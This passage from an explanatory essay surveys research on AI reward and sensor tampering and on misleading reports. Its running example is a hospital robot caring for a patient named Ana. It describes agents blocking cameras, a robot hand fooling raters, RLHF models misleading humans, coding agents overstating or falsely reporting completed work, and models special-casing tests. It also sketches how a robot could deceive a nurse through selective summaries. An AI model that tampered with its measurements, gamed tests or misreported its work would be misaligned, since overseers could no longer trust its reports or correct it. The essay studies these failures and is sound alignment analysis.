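where *S* stands for the features of the world that matter to the task, such as Ana's condition, and the parameter Θ stands for whatever else affects how those features show up in the observation. The camera's angle belongs to Θ, and so does a screen in front of the lens. Some variation in Θ is harmless, since the image also changes when the robot turns its head. The agent tampers with its input if it moves Θ outside the range that the designers intended. The sensor need not be a camera. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes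 it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

A small gridworld (a simulated world made of squares) illustrates the model. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of a goal area. It can see only four squares at a time. Stepping on one special square puts a fake diamond in part of its view, and another special square adds fake rocks. The fakes move with the agent, as though it had taped pictures to its camera lens. A fifth fake clears them all away. The agent earns the most by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, which it can do without moving a real diamond.

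The paper uses the gridworld as an example and reports no training run in it. Its formal claim is that a standard reinforcement learner "may" have an incentive to tamper, because its action can affect Θ, Θ affects the observation, and the observation affects the reward. A causal diagram like this can rule out an incentive when no such path exists, but finding a path doesn't prove there is an incentive, since some links might have no effect in practice.

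Suppose now that the robot holds a photograph of a healthy Ana in front of the camera. The camera still records the light that reaches its lens, so the relation between the image and the complete state of the world hasn't changed. But the relation between the image and Ana has changed, because a fever would have shown in the image before and now it wouldn't. This is why *S* contains only the features that matter to the task.

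The definition therefore depends on what the designers want the camera for. If the hospital had installed it to check the lighting, a photograph of Ana would matter only if it blocked the light. The camera's hardware doesn't indicate the intended range of Θ, so a robot must learn the range some other way in order to respect it.

An agent has less reason to corrupt a sensor that it also needs for planning. If Ana's robot navigates with the same camera that determines its reward, covering the lens with a photograph raises its reward now but may lower it later, when the robot bumps into the bed. If the reward comes from a separate camera on the wall, the robot can cover that one and still see where it is going. A hospital might well install a separate camera as an independent check, but that would remove one of the robot's reasons not to tamper with it. Sharing a sensor also gives only partial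 protection. The agent in the gridworld needs to see only until it knows the way to the goal area, and the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box loses no information.

A reward function that depends on the agent's entire history could in principle give no reward to an agent that has tampered. Everitt and his co-authors describe one for the gridworld that rewards only a single fixed route, in which the agent moves up one square, goes right, and then stops. They point out that such a function has little practical use, because anyone who could write it could program those movements directly. They also discuss computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the diamonds instead of from its view of them.

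### Blocking a camera to score twice

Real agents are much simpler than the ones in these arguments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts a simple reinforcement learner, which may merely associate certain actions with high reward, with a smarter one that understands the world well enough to see that tampering would increase its reward. We can't tell from tampering alone whether an agent has a goal about the sensor or is only repeating what was rewarded in training. An agent with such a goal would also look for another way to alter the sensor when the familiar way stopped working.

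*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies tampering in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, based on an earlier design by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves on a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera looks along the bottom row, and the episode ends when the camera registers a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other in unobserved, and then push in the blocking box.

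The agent receives 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The reward for a second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, so blocking the camera always increases the agent's total reward if there is time for it. The intended reward, which the agent never receives, is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further one, so pushing in both boxes would give a total of 0.

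For most of the experiment the researchers used value iteration instead of training a neural network. Value iteration calculates the best move in each position by working backwards from future rewards, and the researchers varied how many steps ahead it looked. Each agent also received an approval score for every move, an estimate of how useful the move would be for doing the job as intended. Agents that looked only one step ahead followed the approval score and pushed in one box, while agents that looked far ahead blocked the camera despite receiving the same scores.

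The researchers then trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, with ten runs for each method. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera, while those given short-sighted training, on only the immediate reward and approval, learned the intended behaviour. When the short-sighted training started from a network that always blocked the camera, the network unlearned this in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task. In a version with translucent boxes, where the agent had to line up two or three to block the view, agents could plan further ahead before they began to tamper.

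These results can be explained without a goal about the camera. Value iteration produces a table of moves, and the researchers had built the simulation so that a hidden box doesn't end the episode. The table shows that blocking is the best policy for the reward they specified. The networks were rewarded for blocking during training, so their behaviour is a habit as far as anyone can tell, and it disappeared when the training stopped rewarding it. To test for a goal about the camera, researchers would have to give a trained network an unfamiliar way to hide the boxes and see whether the network used it.

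The remedy also has a limit, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Short-sighted training removes only the incentive to prepare now for a later reward. If Ana's robot could raise its reward at once by covering the lens, it could discover this by looking just one step ahead.

### A robot hand seen from one angle

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known case that resembles sensor tampering. OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without writing a reward function. A person picked the better of two short clips, a program found the reward function that best explained such choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot on that function. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to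 the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

Whether this counts as tampering depends partly on the definition. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes the robot hand as reward hacking and reserves "wireheading" for interference with the measurement process. Under Everitt's model, the case is closer to borderline. With the hand in that position, the image looked much the same whether or not the fingers held anything, just as a photograph of Ana looks the same whether or not she has a fever. But a robot can't grasp things without moving its hand through the camera's view, so the designers must have meant to allow this.

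The case is weak evidence about goals under either definition. The robot began with random movements, the raters preferred clips in which it seemed to hold the object, and training made the movements in those clips more common. A robot with no concept of a camera or a rater could have learned the same habit.

A similar failure occurs when a model replaces the human rater. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images against the instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. On a physical arm, with 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after. It was 10.0% when the researchers instead trained the arm on the simulator's record of whether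 it had completed the task.

Here the images accurately showed the wrong drawer open, but the scoring treated this as progress, so guarding the lens would not have helped. Most failed attempts hardly moved anything and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer scored higher, so training replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings. Luo and colleagues removed the effect by rescoring each attempt on images in which they had put the other objects back in their original places. That fix would not work against a robot that covers the lens.

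### An agent that can reset its own gauge

Two experiments from November 2026 gave agents a more direct way to tamper. The earlier one, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a gridworld called DoorKey. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, each agent had three internal "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need rises slowly, like hunger, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing, and the agent receives a reward for the fall. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. In Everitt's model this is input tampering, because it changes the reward function's input and not the function itself.

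The design limits how much reward the agent can get by tampering. The reward at each step is the drop in the sum of the squared needs. Each of the three needs starts at 0.5, so the sum starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. When a need rises later, the agent loses as much reward as the next reset gives back, so the gauges can give at most 0.75 over a whole episode. Reaching the goal adds a reward of up to 1. The best plan is to press the reset once or twice and still reach the goal. On each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, a plan of this kind got a total reward of at least 1.46.

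The agents did not find it. Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs solved the task, and with it only 2 of 80 did. In a second gridworld, all 20 runs solved the task without the reset action and none of 20 did with it. On the 200 DoorKey layouts, the agents with the reset action typically collected about 0.7, less than half of what was available.

The agents' behaviour doesn't show that they came to care about their gauges more than about the task, or that they formed much of a habit of pressing the reset. Even at the end of training, they chose among their seven actions almost at random. An agent acting entirely at random would press the reset on 14% of its steps, and these agents pressed it on between 6% and 27%, depending on the settings. Metoyer describes the result as a failure to learn the task. A likely reason is that occasional presses keep the needs near zero, so that picking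 up the key and opening the door no longer earn much reward, and the agent loses the hints that would have led it to the goal.

Charging for each press restored the task:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task (of 20) | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |
| no reset action | 20 | – |

Metoyer wrongly predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough. The remedy works only if the designers know which action is tampering and can penalize it. A robot in a hospital room can block a camera in many ways, so the designers would first need a reliable way to detect that it had done so.

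The follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), tested whether a reward chosen for how well agents learned from it would resist tampering better than one designed by hand. An automatic search compared candidate rewards, and the search and its final checks took 1,560 training runs. No agent had a reset action during the search. With the winning reward, agents in DoorKey had an average success rate of 0.829 over the course of training. When new agents trained on the same reward with a free reset action, the average fell to 0.136, as Metoyer had predicted before running the test. These agents had the reset action from the beginning, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that has already learned the task would abandon it. But the result suggests that a reward scheme that works well while agents can't reach the sensor may fail once they can.

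### Language models and the bucket

Unlike these agents, language models have learned what cameras and sensors are before they begin. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of older safety gridworlds into text and had four models play them without any training on the task. In one, Tomato Watering, the observed reward depends on how many tomato plants appear to be watered, while a hidden score counts how many actually are. When the agent steps on a particular square, it in effect puts a bucket over its head, and every plant looks watered.

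| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The gaps are real, but they are weak evidence of what the models were pursuing. The prompts left out the goal and the reward structure to keep the models from recognizing the test, so the models were not told to water tomatoes or what the bucket did. The highest possible observed reward is about 55, and a model that understood the bucket and wanted the reward could have come much closer to that. A score of 13 fits a model that occasionally wandered onto an unexplained square. The behavior also can't be a habit that this gridworld had rewarded, since the models had not trained in it.

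Such scores can be misleading in other gridworlds in the set too. In one, where the agent gets a good hidden score for not resisting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. In a boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told. The researchers conclude that missing instructions are not the main cause of the failures. For the tomatoes, the prompt in a proper dissociation test would include an instruction to keep the plants watered and an exact explanation of what the bucket does.

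## Written reports and human judgements as the thing pursued

After the camera image, the next link in Ana's ward is a person. The nurse looks at the image, forms a belief about Ana and writes it down. If *B* is 1 when the nurse believes that Ana is well and 0 otherwise, the causal chain is

*H* → *I* → *B* → *N* → *L*.

A robot whose goal is about the note can edit the file to make the note false, or mislead the nurse into writing a false note herself. Both are report tampering, which means causing a false record, message or human judgement that things are going well. Misleading the nurse is harder to investigate afterwards, because nobody altered the file and the nurse believed what she wrote.

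A nurse is harder to fool than a camera in one respect, because she may wonder why Ana hasn't stirred for an hour and go to check on her. But unlike a camera, she can also be misled by what others tell her. Suppose the robot writes her a summary at the end of each shift. It could truthfully report that Ana ate breakfast and slept until ten, and leave out that she fainted at noon. Designers can try to list and forbid the ways of blocking a camera, but they can't forbid the robot to write to the nurse, since that is part of its job. The same words may inform or mislead her, depending on the facts and on what she already believes. To check the summary, the hospital would need the information the summary was supposed to provide.

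### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the best-known treatment of this difficulty. It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so an AI operates it. A trained model predicts the next camera footage from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge examples of such footage, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search picks the actions whose predicted footage scores best. Some action sequences score well because they stop a robber, but others do so because they end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a false picture in front of the camera.

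If a false picture is in front of the camera, the predictor has to represent that picture somehow to predict what the camera will show, so the information people need is already inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers were honest, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how it worked. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a reporter to answer honestly.

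The training answers come from people who watch simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and say what happened. At least two reporters would match all their answers. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each position (*x*, *y*, *z*), the translator finds the position that holds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator" uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude from them.

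Ana's robot could have a reporter too, trained on the nurse's answers to "Is Ana well?"

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Nurse's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is well and looks well | yes | yes | yes |
| Ana has a fever and looks feverish | no | no | no |
| A crude photograph covers the lens, with the tape showing | no | no | no |
| A perfect photograph covers the lens | no | yes | yes |

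If the training data contain only cases like the first three, both reporters make no errors, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Adding the fourth makes matters worse, because the nurse supplies the labels and the photograph fools her, so her label would count against the translator.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of this argument. Their evaluator rewards the answer she considers most probable given what she can observe. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is a simulator of the evaluation. If she makes none during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour one equally capable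 agent over another may still produce the simulator.

The first theorem is stricter than the bit count for the nurse's labels, because a robustly capable agent is not penalised for using a complicated concept and so never chooses a simpler, slightly less accurate one. The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It gives no probability that training will produce the simulator, and it covers only methods that do not favour any candidate over another. Real training favours some networks over others that fit the data equally well, and developers can also look inside a network. ARC's researchers had already tried to use both better data and these biases in training.

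### Two ways to favour an honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a case in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. They reject a strategy if the breaker finds even one plausible case, because they want one that works however capable the AI becomes.

The builder can get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a colleague who is watching, and then labels the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. The observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. Because the operator's label is correct, a reporter that simulates the observer now gets this case wrong in training,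 while the translator gets it right.

The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks for all hundred weaknesses, as a tireless person might. Its answers therefore match the operator's labels. It fails only where the predictor itself has missed the trick, and there the translator fails too. Later the AI finds an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The predictor models the attack, but the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, because no human could have discovered the theft from the footage. A senior doctor who staged deceptions for Ana's nurse would have the same problem. Her labels would teach the robot to satisfy the best doctor in the hospital, which is an improvement, but the robot could still deceive her.

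Better labels only make the simulated human more competent, so the builder can instead try to penalize the simulator more heavily than the translator. Penalizing complexity alone won't reliably do this. The simulator has to contain a human's whole model of the world, but its size doesn't grow with the predictor, whereas the translator's dictionary may. In the earlier bit count, *K* was the extra length of the hypothesis about the labelling process. If "Ana is well" takes more bits to define in the robot's model than the nurse's way of reading images does, *K* is negative, and the labelling hypothesis is favoured even if the nurse never makes a mistake.

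A more promising penalty depends on the order of computation. The predictor computes events first and the footage last, so a translator can stop once the predictor has computed where the diamond is, while a simulator needs the footage. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation behind the internal values it reads. Suppose a robber puts up a screen and takes the diamond, and the screen may rip later. The translator can report that the diamond is gone once the theft appears in the predictor's calculation, but the simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether the screen rips, since that determines what people will believe.

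The breaker responds with a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then goes ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once he has rigged the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, though he may or may not take it. A reporter can save computation by stopping once it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps on the training data, training may select it. For example, Ana's robot might start playing a recording into the camera at nine, when nobody can yet tell whether her fever will rise by noon. The nurse's noon verdict is already predictable, so reporting that verdict takes less computation than reporting Ana's actual condition.

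ARC then invited outsiders to play the builder. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and gives a counterexample to each main family. One proposal was to penalize reporters that change their answers abruptly. In a series of robberies, for example, the screen might go up faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The world and the translator's answer hardly change between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters the stored text but greatly changes what it represents.

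Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress or have a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Work since then has done more to explain the difficulty than to solve the problem. In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues were still defining the problem precisely, and they offered no solution. Their definition also assumes that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so it leaves out the ontology mismatch that Demski described and ARC considered a central difficulty.

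*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality and includes each evaluator's quality in the input. The trained model is then asked for what an ideal evaluator would want. The method draws on evidence that models often have information about whether their own answers are correct. The model might extend the pattern in the judgements to the truth, or only to what the most demanding evaluator it can represent would want, and a good fit to the training judgements can't show which.

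### Training on approval

SmartVault is hypothetical, but companies have trained language models on human judgements for years. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers produced before and after such training. Although nobody had trained the models to mislead, their answers became more convincing without being correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

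In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated user ratings. In one setting, the models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the others normally. Training had rewarded treating users differently, so a selective verbal habit would explain this result, though a fixed one would not.

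In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Developers have since handed much of the judging to other models, which can also be misled. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what software tools would output. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

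### What agents report about their work

Coding agents now work for long stretches without supervision, and the developer often reads only the report at the end. Yang and colleagues compared each claim in 435 such reports from real sessions with the agent's own record of its actions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record supported, so the figure does not measure how often agents lie.

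They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The high share of overstatements is weaker evidence of a motive than it looks, because the sample would lean towards overstatement even if agents erred equally in both directions. A user who reads that a program works and then sees it crash will complain, but a user who gets more than the report promised has little reason to.

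*AgentSWE* (2026) avoids this bias because its researchers, not dissatisfied users, checked the reports. The benchmark asks coding agents to build and improve other agents. In the tasks that involved creating or optimizing an agent, all nine reports that contradicted the record claimed completion. Four of them vouched for code that had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record. Still, a claim of completion is easier to get wrong than a claim of partial completion, because it is false if any part is missing.

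*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an integrity check. The researchers traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but came from a different experiment, metric or run, so inventing results was the less common failure. An agent may take a number from the wrong run by mistake or because it looks better. One could distinguish the two by checking whether the misplaced numbers are more flattering than the correct ones. The integrity check's pass rate also depends on the judge, since a second judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

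Models have also invented the output of tools they didn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes a test with 500 prompts that asked models to do things like run code or query a database when the necessary tool was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided making something up on 35.1% of them, the later Opus 4.6 on 26.0%, and Claude Mythos Preview on 84.8%. Earlier models often wrote out an imaginary command and its result. That could be an attempt to deceive, but a system trained to continue text would also produce it, because in most transcripts a result follows a command.

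Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a similar improvement. According to Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time on Anthropic's test, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. A drop this large within one company's models suggests that training can reduce false reporting. It doesn't show whether training changed what the newer model pursues or only how it writes summaries.

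### A goal, a habit or an error

The most informative experiment, in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), gave models programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so a program could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 problems, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. They passed by adding a special case that returned the wrong answer for that test. The models were allowed to edit the tests, but none of the cheating runs left an edited test behind.

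The models cheated 55 times, including in runs where Sonnet and Haiku had been warned of a review. In all 52 of their cheats, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned the special case while working, though they mostly wrote no visible text. Ghosh then asked each model for a final report to the user on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the special case.

This rules out plain error, since the models could say what they had done. It also separates two links, because the models made the test result look better than the program was but didn't try to give the user a false belief about it. In Ana's ward, the equivalent would be a robot that warms or cools the thermometer to get the right reading and admits it as soon as the nurse asks, though a nurse who never asked would still be deceived. The robot's goal, if it has one, might be about the reading, but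 probably not about what the nurse believes.

Actions alone can mislead an investigator. In an earlier pilot, the small model Qwen3.5-4B edited a contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and then declared the task done. An investigator who labelled the runs only by the model's actions would have counted nine false reports, but the model mentioned the edit in all nine. When Ghosh forbade editing the tests and told the model to say so if they could not all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs.

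Error remains a serious possible explanation for the false claims in the reports that Yang and colleagues studied. One agent added four to-do items to a list of six and reported that there were now fourteen, a mistake that benefited nobody. But the evidence needed to catch false claims was usually available. When GPT-6 Astra was given the reports and records and asked only to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of those that human annotators had marked, and 87% with a more detailed procedure. The agents could presumably have caught many of them too. An agent that habitually rechecks bad results but accepts good ones will make errors that overstate its success, without ever aiming to. Training that rewards finished-looking work would encourage this habit.

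Several versions of the dissociation test could separate the explanations:

| What the tester does | A goal about reports predicts | A habit predicts | An error predicts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the model did | concealment | disclosure is possible | the mistake again | Ghosh: 55 of 55 cheats disclosed |
| Announces a review | less cheating where the review reaches | little change | perhaps more care | Ghosh: cheating fell by more than half |
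| Reverses the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards | the behaviour reverses | no change | no change | Højmark and colleagues: it reversed in a late o3 checkpoint |
| Makes good work lead to a bad report | the work stays undone | the model does the work | the model does the work | apparently untried |

Sonnet cheated less when the prompt mentioned a reviewer, but other results from the same experiment make it harder to read this as evidence of a goal. On 60 problems, it cheated 22 times with the ordinary prompt, 8 times when the prompt mentioned an AI reviewer and 6 times when it mentioned a human one. It cheated only once when the prompt told it not to special-case the tests. That instruction did not mention a review, so the review notices may have worked partly by making clear what the user wanted. When Ghosh offered a command line that he falsely described as unrecorded, none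 of the four remaining cheats used it. A model trying to escape the reviewer should have used it, although four cases are too few to settle much.

The test with reversed beliefs gives the best evidence for a goal, since neither a fixed habit nor an error explains why the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour reversed. But researchers would have to repeat the test with work reports before applying the result to the agents that wrote "Done" too soon. A model's written reasoning can provide further clues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. But a model may also pursue a good grade without writing about it.

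The untried test corresponds to treating Ana while the camera is broken. In it, a coding agent would find a fault that will harm the user, in a part of the program that the report form doesn't cover. Repairing the fault would use up the time for the assigned task, so the form would show a failure. The user has said that preventing harm matters more than the form, and the agent has shown that it understands both outcomes. An agent that serves the user repairs the fault and accepts the bad report. If the agent completes the form instead, testers could vary what the form rewards to find out whether it is following the report or merely finishing whatever task it was given.

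## Smiley faces and humanlike decoys

A robot can also fail its patient even when the camera footage and the nurse's reports are accurate. Suppose Ana's robot moves her to a storeroom and puts a lifelike doll in her bed, with warm skin and a contented face. The doll is a decoy, something that has the features an AI uses to recognise humans but is not human. If the robot's goal is about those features, it counts the doll as a patient who is well, even if the doll deceives nobody else, and adding a second camera would not change this.

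The argument about decoys began in a dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, long before any AI could make a decoy. Much of the later debate repeats points that one or the other wrote between 2001 and 2008.

### A proposal to hard-wire happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed controlling what a machine values instead of giving it rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into a more intelligent machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they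 are not.

Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to one number such as average happiness, because the deaths of unhappy people would raise the average. He wanted the machine to act like a mother who values each of her children and attends to the one who needs her most. But his plan makes the learned recogniser the machine's value pointer, so the finished machine will try to bring about whatever the recogniser accepts as a happy human.

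In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected on the SL4 mailing list that a euphoria drug would satisfy such a recogniser, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it could replace people. Hibbard replied that this described a reflex, not an intelligent mind. An intelligent mind, he argued, builds a model of the world that links happiness with family, shelter, freedom and friends. He gave the example of a baby, whose simple values about warmth, milk and smiles grow into rich values about its mother. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

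His marriage is a real example of a pointer that reaches back along the causal chain, from a sound to a person, and it shows that human brains can learn this way. Intelligence alone may not be enough, though, because a human brain comes with much that a machine built around a happiness recogniser might lack.

The dispute resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether the recogniser would class a tiny picture of a smiley face with a smiling human, and whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people, and that it would "certainly not be fooled". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it needs an AI intelligent enough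 to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

### Telling two things apart and counting only one

As Yudkowsky pointed out, a program can tell two images apart by comparing them pixel by pixel. To sort them into positive and negative cases, it also needs a rule *c* that assigns + or − to every image, and the images don't contain that rule. An AI may therefore know that *x* is a smiling woman and *y* is a cluster of molecules and still classify both as positive (*c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*) = +), just as a shopkeeper can tell a worn banknote from a crisp one and accept both.

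*Magical Categories* (2008) illustrates the gap with a story that Yudkowsky had never managed to trace to a source. The US Army trains a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classifies another 100 photographs correctly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky's 2006 email reversed the story. If the army had wanted a weather detector and supplied the same photographs, a network that learned to detect tanks would have been just as much a failure. A larger network trained on the same examples would not necessarily do better.

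*Magical Categories* illustrates the logic with two small datasets. The first has eleven labelled examples, and the second has eleven new things the AI encounters after becoming superintelligent.

| Item | In the training data? | Intended concept | Rival concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | yes, labelled + | + | + |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | yes, labelled − | − | − |
| Another smile | no | + | + |
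| New frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | no | − | − |
| Two molecular smiley faces | no | − | + |

Both concepts fit every training example, and they differ on only two of the eleven new items. All 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to label the new items are compatible with the training data.

For real images the number of possibilities is far larger. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, each of which can take two values, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept assigns + or − to each of them, which gives

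2^(2^65,536)

possible concepts. Each labelled image halves the number that remain, so after *n* different images there are 2^(2^65,536 − *n*) left. Labels alone could single out one concept only if somebody labelled every possible image. A learner that generalizes at all must therefore rely on inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some concepts over others.

The count proves that training data alone cannot determine which concept a learner acquires, but it doesn't prove that the learner will acquire the wrong one. Almost all of the counted concepts are random patterns of pluses and minuses that no practical learner would choose. The same count applies to the concept of a cat, which networks learn very well. The dispute is therefore about whether a learner's bias agrees with ours on the unusual things that a powerful AI could make.

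The earlier count in bits suggests one way it might not. "A smiling face on a living person" takes longer to state than "a smiling face", and if every face in training belongs to a living person, the extra words correct no errors. A learner that prefers short concepts would then leave the living person out. Suppose trainers include ten smiling dolls, labelled negative, among 1,000 examples. Correcting the shorter concept's ten errors would take about 81 bits, so the learner would prefer the longer concept if its extra words take fewer bits than that. They should take far fewer for a learner that already has the concept of a person. But "a smiling face not made of plastic" would also exclude the ten dolls, and it would still include a smiling wax figure.

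Labels for tiny artificial faces would also arrive too late. Yudkowsky explained that a young AI can't make such faces, so nobody tells it that they don't count. Once it can make them, people's frowns of protest are far outweighed by the vast number of artificial smiles. In a version he wrote for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the AI starts by making real people smile, which even looks like experimental confirmation of the method.

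### Agreement about what a human is

Hibbard's best reply, on June 15, 2006, was that people constantly depend on one another's classifications and agree well enough to know what others mean. Hibbard argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications will learn to classify as they do. People will disagree on borderline cases, but a molecular smiley face is not one of them, since there is "pretty unanimous consensus" on what counts as human.

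This answers the charge that he had confused telling things apart with classifying them. Hibbard accepted Yudkowsky's wording, that the AI must "classify in the same way humans do", and gave a reason to expect that it would. The reason applies well to today's language models. If you describe the tiny faces to one and ask whether they are happy people, it will say no.

Yudkowsky thought such agreement would fail in situations nobody had considered. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman who breathed for years with severe brain damage while courts decided whether to withdraw her feeding tube. An AI could not learn how to decide her case from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, because the considerations that mattered played no part in labelling the pictures. People would have to settle such a case by moral argument. The example is a good argument against freezing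 a concept of "person" early, but it gives little support to the smiley-face example, because people reject smiley faces without any argument.

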